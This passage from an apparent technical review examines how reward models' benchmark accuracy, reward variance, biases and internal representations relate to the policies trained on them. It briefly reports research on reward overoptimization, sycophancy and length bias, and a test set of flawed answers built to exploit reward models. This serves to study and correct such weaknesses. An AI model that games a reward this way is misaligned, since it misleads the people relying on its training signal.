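Using five responses per prompt instead of two improved prediction only slightly, raising the correlation from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. The best-performing measure, a rank correlation called ξ, reached 0.68 and 0.69, respectively. For a fixed total number of responses, adding responses per prompt was generally better than adding prompts, though the advantage shrank as the test set grew. For a fixed number of human comparisons, extra responses per prompt helped for best-of-n but made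 no significant difference for PPO.

The topic of the test prompts mattered too. Accuracy on math prompts correlated at 0.61 with best-of-n results on math, but only at 0.15 with PPO results. Best-of-n treats each prompt separately, whereas PPO trains one policy on all of them, so what it learns from one kind of prompt can affect its responses to others.

### Benchmark scores and shared lineage

Public reward models differ in more ways than the share of flipped labels. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested 113 of them on 1,865 prompts, most of which required picking one correct response out of four. They then used each model to choose the best of 16 responses on seven other benchmarks, covering skills such as math, coding and factual recall. The correlation between the two sets of results was 0.87. This is higher than in the experiment with flipped labels, perhaps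 because the 113 models ranged from poor to excellent.

Reinforcement learning gave different results. Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Weak reward models produced weak policies, but among reward models that suited the training setup, those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies that performed similarly. Some of this similarity may arise because they reported the best checkpoint from each run, so overoptimization late in training had little effect on the reported results.

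Several high-scoring reward models produced poor policies. This happened when the reward model started from a different model than the policy did, and to a lesser extent when its training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Changing the weight on the KL penalty didn't remove the effect of the starting model. Malik and colleagues conclude that developers should apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own base model.

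Even the mismatched lineages were surprisingly close. For example, a reward model built on Llama 3.1 Instruct counts as a mismatch when it trains a Tulu policy, although both descend from the Llama 3.1 base model and differ only in their later training. A reward model with the policy's lineage presumably starts with hidden states more like the policy's, so this result is an indirect hint that internals might matter, but nobody measured the hidden states. The reward model may instead score the policy's writing style more accurately because it has seen similar text.

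How well a benchmark predicts the optimized policy also depends on what the benchmark tests. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can recognize what a particular user wants. Across six reward models, the Spearman correlation between benchmark rank and policy rank was 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for PPO. Ma, Gao and colleagues call these correlations strong because older personalized benchmarks did worse, but with six models neither can be distinguished from zero.

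### An accurate reward model can teach slowly

Accuracy doesn't measure how much a reward model's scores vary across the policy's own responses to a prompt. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls the variance of these scores reward variance.

The simplest case is a policy with one adjustable number per response and no KL penalty. Small training steps then raise the average score at a rate of

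Σ π(y)² (r(y) − r̄)²

where π(y) is the probability of response y and r̄ the average score. Since no probability exceeds 1, this rate can't exceed the reward variance. If all the likely responses score nearly the same, the policy barely moves.

For real language models, a small gradient at the start doesn't prove that training will be slow, because the gradient might grow quickly. Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives are small as well. The time any reward, including the gold reward, needs to rise by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3. Reducing the variance a thousandfold raises this minimum tenfold.

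A perfectly accurate reward model can still improve a policy slowly. Suppose a policy writes responses A and B equally often and almost never writes C, and the correct order is C, then B, then A. One reward model scores C at 1, B at 0.01 and A at 0, so its accuracy is 100%. Another scores B at 1, A at 0 and C at −1, so it gets two of the three pairs wrong. Yet the gold reward initially rises about 100 times as fast with the second model, because it scores A and B much further apart, and those are the responses the policy usually writes. The first model would eventually lead the policy to C, while the second would leave it at B. Reward variance therefore affects how fast a policy improves, and accuracy more strongly affects where it ends up.

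To test this, the team trained reward models on different mixtures of pairs from the initial policy, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, and pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They also made a perfectly accurate model by compressing the gold reward's score differences without changing the order of the scores. They normalized all the scores to the same scale.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
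|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts with the policy's responses | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half of prompts | 0.56 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| No prompts | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed gold reward | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the training prompts, the perfectly accurate reward model had raised the gold reward much less than less accurate ones had. At first, training on some proxies raised the gold reward more than training on it directly. Across six reward models on UltraFeedback, the rise in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy. The correlation with accuracy is negative because of the deliberately compressed model, so it shouldn't be generalized. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the rise best, with a correlation of 0.94. With longer training, the proxies' advantage shrank, and the gold reward sometimes fell.

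The same reward model can also separate one policy's responses well and another's poorly. When Razin and colleagues used four public reward models to train several policies, the best reward model depended on the policy. One had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in proxy reward, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest gains in gold reward. Best-of-n, by contrast, uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it.

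*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, examines which individual errors matter. It proves that if two reward functions differ only on responses the initial policy rarely writes, the policies trained on them stay close for a limited time. The guarantee weakens quickly because the maximum probability it allows for those responses shrinks exponentially with training time. This qualifies the third section's formula for the optimal policy, in which a rare response with a very high score can dominate, since a short training run may end before the policy reaches that optimum.

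A reward model's error can also help training. Training increases the probability of a response in proportion to how often the policy already writes it, so a common but mediocre response can gain probability faster than a rare excellent one. The policy can then stall on the mediocre response for an arbitrarily long time. A reward model that mistakenly gives that response a low score prevents this. Shang and colleagues designed versions of accuracy that weight errors by the harm they do in training. These usually predicted RLHF results better than standard accuracy, although the correlation was sometimes still weak.

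All of these differences are in the scores, and researchers can measure them by sampling from the policy. If two internally different reward models produced different policies, the cause might simply be that one model's scores separated the policy's responses better.

### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

Developers often find a specific flaw in a reward model, such as a preference for long responses, and correct the score for it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy against a public reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens. As the penalty increased, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on factual questions from TriviaQA fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change.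 Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at their initial levels.

The paper's explanation is that optimization pressure moved from length to confidence. It is also possible that shorter answers simply left less room for hedging and for working toward the right answer. Either way, the penalty changed features that nobody had targeted. Because the penalty was outside the reward model, the hidden states for any given response were identical with and without it, so comparing them would not have predicted these changes.

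A test that pools responses to different prompts can hide length bias. Across a whole set of test responses, a published correction for length reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04. Among responses to the same prompt, however, four of the five reward models now favored shorter ones, and in three the correlation was stronger than before the correction. The second comparison is the relevant one because a policy chooses only among responses to the same prompt.

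Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed test set can always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or goes too far, even if the true reward is known. In their proof, the test set and both versions of the reward stay fixed, but four different initial policies lead to four different outcomes with identical test results. The theorem doesn't show that such cases are common, and measuring the optimized policies directly distinguishes the outcomes. The team also surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases, and none reported enough to confirm that the correction had succeeded.

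### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

The closest thing to a test of whether a reward model's reasons matter uses generative reward models, which write an explanation before choosing a response. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two with nearly equal accuracy on three benchmarks and used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen policy.

| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
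| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy on PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% |
| Correct verdicts with a wrong reason, HelpSteer3 | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| Trained policy | kept improving | collapsed |

The reward rose steadily in both runs. Lai and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Pro judge the reasons by checking each explanation against a reference. RRM-32B gave wrong reasons more often on all three benchmarks. The paper reports that accuracy combined with how well a model's reasons match the reference predicts RLHF results better than accuracy alone.

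This suggests that a measure of how a reward model reaches its verdicts can predict what accuracy does not. But a written explanation is an output and may not describe the computation behind the verdict. Ordinary reward models also don't write explanations. Finally, Qwen3-14B belongs to the same model family as the policy, which may have contributed to its success.

### How much accuracy leaves unexplained

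In the two largest comparisons, the share of variation in outcomes that accuracy doesn't explain is 1 − r², where r is the Pearson correlation. The last column shows the typical error of a prediction based on accuracy, compared with the error from always guessing the average outcome.

| Comparison | r | Unexplained variation | Remaining prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues, best-of-16 | 0.87 | 24% | 49% |
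| Wen and colleagues, best-of-n | 0.75 | 43% | 66% |
| Wen and colleagues, PPO | 0.64 | 59% | 77% |

Accuracy therefore leaves between a quarter and three fifths of the variation unexplained, and the unexplained share is largest in reinforcement learning. Internal similarity could account for only part of it. Some is chance, since repeated training runs with the same reward also produce different policies. Reward variance and where errors fall in the ranking probably explain some more, and both are easier to measure than hidden states.

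When two reward models have the same accuracy, accuracy cannot explain any difference between their policies. The table also reports only how much reward a policy earns. Two policies can earn the same gold reward with quite different responses, so accuracy may be an even worse predictor of whether policies diverge than of their quality.

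## What has been found inside reward models with similar scores?

In the closest direct comparison, two reward models with nearly equal accuracy formed their preferences in broadly similar ways across layers but reacted in opposite ways to confident wording and formatting. Both findings rest on very few examples. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) examined Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM, two public reward models built on 8-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3. They ordered 93.5% and 94.2% of a set of diagnostic pairs correctly, so they agree on between 87.7% and 99.3% of those pairs. The study didn't train a policy on either model.

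### How a score builds up

Each layer of a Transformer has two components. Attention moves information between tokens, and an MLP (a small, ordinary neural network) then processes each token separately. Both add a vector to the hidden state, so the last hidden state is a sum, and multiplying it by the reward head φ splits the score into parts:

score = φᵀh₀ + Σ φᵀaₗ + Σ φᵀmₗ + constant

Here h₀ is the hidden state before the first layer, and aₗ and mₗ are what attention and the MLP add at layer l. Nadaf calls the running total after each layer the Reward Lens. It estimates the score if the network stopped at that layer. For a preference pair, the difference between the two responses' running totals shows how the preference forms across layers.

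The two models' curves had correlations of 0.85 on helpfulness, 0.81 on safety and 0.84 on correctness, each measured on a single preference pair. These figures are weaker evidence of similarity than they look, because any two curves that start near zero and climb to a final value will correlate. For example, a curve that rises steadily through the network has a correlation of about 0.63 with one that stays at zero until the last fifth of the layers.

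A better-sampled measure suggests that the two models differ. On 200 pairs each for helpfulness, safety and correctness, and 95 for verbosity, Skywork typically reached half of its final gap about 90% of the way through the network. ArmoRM reached it at 64% to 78%, depending on the kind of pair, and varied much more from one pair to the next. Part of this difference may be an artifact, because the lens doesn't measure the score that ArmoRM gives. ArmoRM scores 19 separate qualities and combines them with weights that depend on the prompt, but Nadaf used the average of the 19 heads as φ.

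For each kind of pair, Nadaf also identified the ten components that contributed most to the gap. Any two of these lists shared nine or ten components in Skywork and six to eight in ArmoRM. This suggests that Skywork uses the same components to judge safety and helpfulness, while ArmoRM's components are more specialized. These overlaps are within each model, so they don't measure how similar the two models are to each other.

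The opposite reactions come from a test that compares a response with an altered version that is longer, more confident, more heavily formatted or more flattering. The table gives Cohen's d, the average change in score divided by its standard deviation. A positive value means the model gives the altered version a higher score on average.

| Alteration | Skywork | ArmoRM | Pairs tested |
|---|---|---|---|
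| Length | −1.13 | −0.02 | 3 |
| Confidence | −2.08 | +2.40 | 2 |
| Formatting | −0.95 | +0.91 | 2 |
| Sycophancy | −5.82 | −11.92 | 2 |

Two pairs can't establish the signs, and a standard deviation estimated from two numbers can be far too small, which inflates d. If the signs held up on a larger sample, the difference would matter for optimization, because one model would push a policy toward confident answers and the other away from them, even though their accuracies differ by less than a point.

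### Large contributions that make no difference

Nadaf's main finding is that a component's attribution, meaning its contribution to the score, didn't predict the effect of activation patching on that component. Activation patching replaces a component's output on the preferred response with its output on the rejected one, reruns the rest of the network and measures how much the score changes.

Nadaf patched all 64 components of each model on one helpfulness pair, one safety pair and one correctness pair, then compared how the components ranked by attribution and by the effect of patching them. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings averaged −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM. Four of the six correlations were negative, and none was above 0.13. On the helpfulness pair, Skywork's last MLP had the largest attribution, 5.6 points, but patching it had almost no effect, while patching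 the first MLP changed the score by 30.3 points.

Nadaf explains this by redundancy, arguing that other components can compensate for a late MLP but nothing downstream can repair damage to the first layers. However, the patching results are also hard to interpret. Swapping every activation at once would turn one response's score into the other's, a gap that averaged 6.4 points on helpfulness pairs, yet patching a single component can change the score by 30 points. Some of that effect probably comes from giving the later layers a mixture of two texts that no real input would produce. The experiment shows that the two methods disagree, but it doesn't establish which is more reliable.

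In the same study, Nadaf also extracted directions in the hidden states for six concepts, by contrasting texts that express a concept with texts that don't, and measured the cosine of the angle between each direction and φ. A positive cosine should mean that the model rewards the concept. Skywork's cosines were 0.34 for agreement, 0.32 for verbosity and 0.26 for confidence, yet it gave lower scores to flattering, longer and more confident responses in the test above. Hedging, the opposite of confidence, also had a positive cosine, 0.25. Perhaps all six directions contain something in common, such as fluent prose, that Skywork does reward.

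Adding the directions to the hidden states changed Skywork's score linearly. For every concept, the slope was about 2.9 times the cosine, as expected when a vector is added just before a linear head, so the slopes provide almost no information beyond the cosines.

Similar hidden-state geometry, as measured by CKA for example, is limited evidence that two reward models compute their scores in the same way. Two models can have similar hidden states at a layer that barely affects their scores. They can also write to the score in the same layers while depending on different layers. To show that two reward models use a feature in the same way, researchers have to change that feature in both and compare the effects on their scores.

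### Biases as directions that can be removed

Some work does intervene, by looking for a bias as a direction in the last hidden state and deleting it. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, did this with five reward models and call it mechanistic reward shaping. To find the direction for length, for example, they averaged the hidden states of long correct answers to math problems, subtracted the average for concise correct answers, and scaled the result to length 1. If p is that direction and h a hidden state, the corrected state is

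h − (pᵀh) p

With a linear head, this gives the same scores as keeping h fixed and replacing φ with φ − (pᵀφ) p. The original and corrected reward models can therefore be identical except for their heads, as in the first toy case in the third section.

Three of the five models came from Skywork's second generation and shared a training pipeline, but they started from different language models. The other two were a Llama-based model from the Allen Institute for AI and an older, weaker one based on Microsoft's DeBERTa. Fein and colleagues compared the models' scores for concise correct answers, wrong answers of about the same length, and correct answers that Llama had padded to an average of 477 words. The DeBERTa model favored the padded answers. Several newer models had the opposite bias and often scored a padded correct answer below a short wrong one, probably because their developers had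 overcorrected for the well-known preference for long answers.

All five models also scored wrong answers higher when they were stated plainly than when they followed an expression of doubt. Putting the doubt before a correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Removing one direction greatly reduced this bias. In multiple-choice tests, all five favored some answer positions over others, and the correction helped three of them.

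The same correction can have opposite effects on two similar models. Fein and colleagues appended "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to each answer and checked whether the label a reward model scored highest matched how often the model was right. The table gives the Spearman correlation for two of the strongest public reward models, both from the same pipeline.

| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters | Original | Half of the confidence component removed | All of it removed |
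|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Qwen3 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 |

In the Qwen-based model, the confidence directions seem to have carried mostly bias, so removing them doubled the correlation. In the Llama-based model, they apparently carried useful information too. This is better evidence than Nadaf's that comparable reward models differ internally, because it comes from an intervention on a large set of questions. The difference probably comes from the base models, as with the inherited preferences for "love" and "freedom" in the fourth section, but one model of each kind isn't enough to prove it.

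The length correction also worked in best-of-n sampling. With 64 candidates for each of 512 prompts, it lowered the average strength of the correlation between length and reward within a prompt from 0.10 to 0.04. On math problems, the correlation fell from 0.076 to 0.007 and the accuracy of the chosen answers rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues call this no worse, but they counted any drop of less than 5 points that way, and 5 points is about the spread among the top five models on the leaderboard.

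Two biases resisted removal: sycophancy and sensitivity to style. On questions that the models got right without a user's suggestion, they preferred the response that agreed with a user's wrong suggestion in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing a direction for agreement couldn't reduce this without side effects, such as making the models less willing to agree with users who were right. The models' scores also correlated with how typical a response was of one language model compared with nine others. These correlations averaged only about 0.1 in strength but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for particular language models. This sensitivity to style may partly explain why Malik and colleagues got poor policies when the reward model and the policy started from different models.

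### Editing the reward head

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo et al., 2026) removes several directions at once. It includes a test of 1,203 pairs, each with a good response and a flawed one designed to exploit reward models, for example by citing fake authorities, skipping a step of legal reasoning or answering a slightly different question. Lawyers helped write the professional questions, and the flawed answers to those questions are almost the same length as the good ones.

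Models with similar overall scores on the test can score very differently on particular kinds of pairs. Two Llama-based reward models, GRM and FsfairX, preferred the good response in 74% and 72% of pairs overall. On pairs involving fake or unsupported authority, GRM scored 55% and FsfairX 81%. On pairs involving off-topic answers, GRM scored 89% and FsfairX 54%. The two models must therefore disagree on at least a quarter of the authority pairs and at least a third of the off-topic pairs.

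To correct a model, Liu and colleagues took the three or four professional categories where it did worst and selected the training pairs that had fooled it. For each category they averaged the difference between the hidden states of the flawed and the good response. The resulting directions span a subspace, and with P as the projection onto it, the new head is

φ_new = φ − αPφ

With α = 1, the subspace has no effect on the head's score. The best α was above 1 for all eight models tested, and 2.5 for one, so the edited heads penalize what they previously rewarded.

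The edit raised accuracy on the targeted categories by 15 to 36 points. The gains for individual models average 24 points, although the paper's summary gives 21.1. Accuracy on the other categories changed little. The paper's text reports that it improved in all eight models, but it fell slightly in three. Liu and colleagues didn't train policies on the edited models. The length penalty in the previous section had side effects, so a policy trained on an edited reward model may not be better overall.

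A further analysis by Liu and colleagues suggests that a general preference for polished writing doesn't fully explain these weaknesses. They split each direction into the part it shares with a general style direction and a remainder. Removing only the style direction lowered accuracy on the targeted categories by 0.8 points on average, while removing only the remainder raised it by 5.3 points. Removing the whole original direction raised it by 16.7 points.

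### What sparse autoencoders exposed

Both of these methods start from a suspected bias. Sparse autoencoders can find features that nobody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild hidden states from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few at a time:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + constant

Each dᵢ is a feature's direction, and fᵢ is how strongly that feature is active. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. At the last layer of a reward model, feature i adds fᵢ(φᵀdᵢ) to the score, so the dictionary also shows how much each feature raises or lowers the score. Nadaf's library includes this calculation, but he had not yet run it on Skywork or ArmoRM.

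*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to a reward model of about 7 billion parameters, trained on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless replies. Some of the model's features lowered the score for web addresses, repeated text and "I don't know". Others raised it for thanks followed by "No problem!" and for conceding that the user was right. For example, adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score. Deleting the features usually removed only part of the score difference such text made, so something else in the network was also raising or lowering scores for the same things.

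A reader of the study then counted phrases in the training data. Web addresses appeared only in the rejected response in 940 pairs and only in the preferred one in 199. For "I don't know", the counts were 230 and 165. The reward model had apparently turned these loose correlations into general rules. The model was weak. Another commenter asked whether reading its highest-scoring responses would have exposed the same rules, which the study didn't test.

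Later work uses the features to build or repair reward models. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cuts a Llama model off halfway, attaches a frozen autoencoder there and trains a linear head on its features. In the 8-billion-parameter version, a score is a weighted sum of at most 192 active features out of 65,536. One feature with a positive weight responds to calculations and programming, and another to ethical considerations such as privacy. *SAFER* (2025) finds features related to safety by comparing how strongly they respond to preferred and rejected answers. *SteerRM* (2026) writes the same response in different formats, finds the features that react to the format and suppresses them when the model is in use.

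Autoencoders trained separately on two reward models produce dictionaries whose features aren't matched to each other. Feature 500 in one may be unrelated to feature 500 in the other, so these studies don't show which features the two models share.

### Crosscoders, and why they are hard to trust

Crosscoders are designed for that comparison, which researchers call model diffing. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. Both models read the same text, and the crosscoder describes their hidden states with one list of features. A feature has a single activation fᵢ for both models but a separate direction for each. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, give the training loss for models A and B as

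(error in rebuilding A) + (error in rebuilding B) + λ Σ fᵢ (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

The last term keeps the number of active features small. After training, the ratio ‖dᵢᴬ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖) shows which models have a feature. A value near 0.5 means both do, a value near 1 means only A does, and a value near 0 means only B does.

Many features that appear exclusive to one model are present in both. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) compared the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 before and after chat training. The crosscoder identified thousands of features as exclusive to the chat model. When the researchers measured how much each feature helped explain each model's hidden states, most turned out to be present in both.

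Dumas and colleagues traced the errors to the penalty in the last term of the loss. This penalty can shrink a feature's direction to zero in the model where the feature is slightly less important. It can also split one shared feature into two copies, one for each model, without increasing the loss. The false features disappeared when the researchers replaced the penalty with a rule that keeps only a fixed number of the strongest activations.

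Even then, crosscoders are biased toward shared features, because a shared feature reduces the error for two models while using only one dictionary entry. An exclusive feature has to be active more often to reduce the error as much. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many of the exclusive features responded to unrelated texts.

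For models with a common origin, a simpler method worked better than the crosscoder. Dumas and colleagues trained an ordinary autoencoder on the difference between the base and chat models' hidden states. They tested how well each method could make the base model's hidden states produce the chat model's behavior. The autoencoder closed 88% of the gap, compared with 60% for the crosscoder. The part of the hidden states that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct also closed 60% on its own, so the crosscoder had missed much of what mattered. Training an autoencoder on differences would suit two reward models trained from the same pretrained network, but not models whose neurons don't correspond, because subtracting their hidden states would be meaningless.

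In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) extended crosscoders to models with different architectures by reserving part of the dictionary for each model. Comparing Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, they found a feature in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. Strengthening either feature changed that model's answers as expected. In another comparison, they found an unanticipated feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text.

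These examples were exceptions, as most of the features in the reserved parts didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behavior. In tests with known answers, the new design found more of the real differences but usually also raised more false alarms. The results also varied between runs. The feature for the Party's positions appeared in all five runs and the one for American exceptionalism in four. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore recommend first using crosscoders to find candidate features, then intervening on each one.

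*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) reports the opposite error. In two models trained separately from scratch, a standard crosscoder classed many features as shared even though their directions in the two models were nearly unrelated. I'm not convinced that this is a mistake, because separately trained networks have no common coordinates, so a feature that both models have could still point in unrelated directions.

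Nobody appears to have published a crosscoder comparison of two reward models. Besides the pairs above, published comparisons cover language models before and after alignment training, as in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026), and successive stages of pretraining, as in *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025). A crosscoder comparison of reward models would also need to account for their heads. In the toy case where only the heads differ, a crosscoder would find features for quality and length in both models but miss the difference between the heads. Multiplying each feature's direction by that model's own head would reveal this difference.

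### The same network and data with a different readout

A change in how the score is computed can be enough to make two reward models with equal accuracy generalize differently. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* compares ordinary reward models, which it calls explicit, with implicit ones. An implicit reward model has no reward head. Its score is

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

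where π is the language model in training, π_ref is the same model before training and β is a constant. A response scores highly if training has made it more probable. This is the third section's formula for the optimal policy, solved for the reward.

The researchers trained both types from the same six language models, which have 1 to 8 billion parameters, using the same preference pairs and loss. The table shows average accuracy on three kinds of test. "New wording" tests use the same kind of task with differently written responses, and "new subject" tests use a different kind of task.

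| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | Same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Math | New wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Math | New subject | 50.5% | 51.7% |
| General chat | Same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | New wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | New subject | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The first two rows are the most relevant. On held-out problems from the training source, explicit and implicit models are so accurate that they must agree on at least 94% of pairs. On math problems from another benchmark, they must disagree on at least 47%. After training on chat, however, the implicit models did better than the explicit ones on math and code.

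The paper's explanation starts from a single training step. Suppose that the step raises the score of a preferred response with hidden state h⁺ relative to a rejected one with h⁻. If the hidden states themselves stay fixed, the explicit score of some other response, with hidden state h, changes in proportion to

hᵀ(h⁺ − h⁻)

Training an explicit reward model to prefer a response also raises the score of a paraphrase with a similar hidden state, because only the hidden states matter. In an implicit reward model, the effect also depends on which tokens the two responses share, and the paraphrase can lose reward where the tokens differ. In a small experiment on agreeing or disagreeing with statements, both types of model ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models stayed perfect, but the implicit models' accuracy fell to about 2%, which means that they ranked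 nearly every pair backwards.

A rival explanation is that implicit models have a harder task, because they must learn to write good responses to recognize them. The researchers tested this with the puzzle of finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Such routes are hard to find but easy to check. Implicit models recognized correct routes 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than explicit models, even though they could not produce any.

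The theory assumes fixed hidden states, but training changed the whole network in the experiments, so the two types may differ in their hidden states as well as their readouts. The paper doesn't measure the models' internal similarity or use them to train policies. It gives the clearest case so far of reward models that score almost the same on one test and very differently on another, because of a design choice that the first test couldn't detect.

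## Does internal difference predict different behavior on new inputs?

Internal difference sometimes predicts different behavior on new inputs, at least among text classifiers. In a set of 100 classifiers fine-tuned from the same pretrained network, the further a model's hidden states were from those of the best model, the worse it usually did on unfamiliar examples. This link nearly disappeared in another set, where the models' pretraining also differed.

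No published study appears to test this directly on reward models, so the evidence has to come from classifiers and language models. Christian and colleagues came closest by comparing ten public reward models, but they applied representational similarity analysis to the models' rankings of one-word answers rather than to their hidden states. The text classifiers are fairly similar to reward models, because both are pretrained language models with a small new output layer, trained further on labeled text.

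### Which changes should a measure detect?

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) evaluate similarity measures by their sensitivity and specificity. A good measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do (sensitivity) and ignore changes that don't (specificity). They tested CKA, Procrustes distance and several versions of CCA. The main CCA version, projection-weighted CCA, gives more weight to correlations that account for more of the hidden states.

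To test specificity, they compared pairs of BERT models, copies of a 2018 Google language model pretrained with different random seeds. The same layer should do roughly the same job in both copies, so it should be closer to its counterpart than to distant layers of its own network. Projection-weighted CCA failed this test, placing layer 7 closer to every other layer of its own network than to layer 7 of the other. CKA did best, placing a layer closer to its counterpart than to layers three away in its own network. With Procrustes distance, the gap had to be four or five layers.

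To test sensitivity, Ding and colleagues deleted principal components, the directions along which hidden states vary, from BERT's last layer, starting with those of least variance. They then trained a linear classifier on what was left to tell positive movie reviews from negative ones. They counted the deletion as detectable once the distance between the original and reduced hidden states exceeded the distance between those of two models trained from different random seeds.

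| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Classifier accuracy by then (originally 80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

Guessing would give 50%, so by the time CKA registered the damage, the classifier had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

The formulas show why. If the deleted components hold a share s of the variance, the squared Procrustes distance is 2 − 2√(1 − s). CKA becomes √(1 − q), where q is the deleted share of the sum of *squared* variances, and squaring means that small components barely affect it. Suppose one component has a variance of 10 and ninety others have 0.1 each. Deleting the ninety removes 47% of the variance. The squared Procrustes distance rises to 0.55 out of 2, while CKA only falls from 1 to 0.996. A reward head that used only those ninety components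 would lose all of its input.

### From intuition to measured behavior

Both tests assume that we know in advance which networks are alike. Ding and colleagues replaced this assumption with a procedure based on what the networks do:

1. Collect a set of models, or layers of models, that vary in some respect, such as the random seed.
2. Take the one with the highest accuracy on some task as the reference.
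3. For each of the others, compute the distance between its hidden states and the reference's, and the gap between their accuracies.
4. Report the rank correlation between the distances and the gaps.

The table gives Spearman correlations, averaged over layers when several were tested separately. A high correlation means that models that differ more from the reference internally also perform less like it.

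| What varied | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed and layer | Linear classifier, questions and answers | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Pretraining seed and deleted components | Linear classifier, movie reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | HANS | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonym test | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
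| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Number test | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Training seed, image classifiers | Corrupted images | 0.06 | 0.06 | – |

The first two rows are the easy cases, because deleting components or moving to another layer changes a network's hidden states drastically. The HANS row is more relevant to reward models. Its 100 models all started from the same pretrained BERT and learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentence pairs from the MNLI dataset. They did about equally well on ordinary pairs, but HANS contains pairs on which simple shortcuts fail. For example, "The dog scared the cat" and "The dog was scared by the cat" share nearly all their words, but the second doesn't follow from the first. On pairs of this kind, the models' accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60%.

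Ding and colleagues computed the distances only on ordinary MNLI sentences, so the hidden states on familiar inputs carried some information about accuracy on unfamiliar ones. A developer comparing two reward models that agree on a test set would want this kind of information.

How well internal difference predicted behavior depended on the layer. At layer 7, CKA's correlation with HANS accuracy gaps was 0.66, as good as any measure's. At layer 12, the last, it was only 0.19, compared with 0.47 for Procrustes distance and 0.57 for projection-weighted CCA. On this evidence, CKA would be the worst of the three measures to use on a reward model's last layer.

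The procedure also uses information a developer may not have. Picking the reference model requires knowing the models' accuracy on HANS, and a developer who knew that would have little need to examine hidden states. Two models equally far from the reference may be far from each other, and an accuracy gap does not capture disagreement between equally accurate models.

HANS accuracy also tends to rise with ordinary accuracy among these 100 models. Ding and colleagues don't report whether hidden states still predict HANS accuracy among models with the same ordinary accuracy. Hidden states would help someone choose between two reward models that are both 70% accurate only if they predict differences that ordinary accuracy doesn't.

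### When the pretraining varies too

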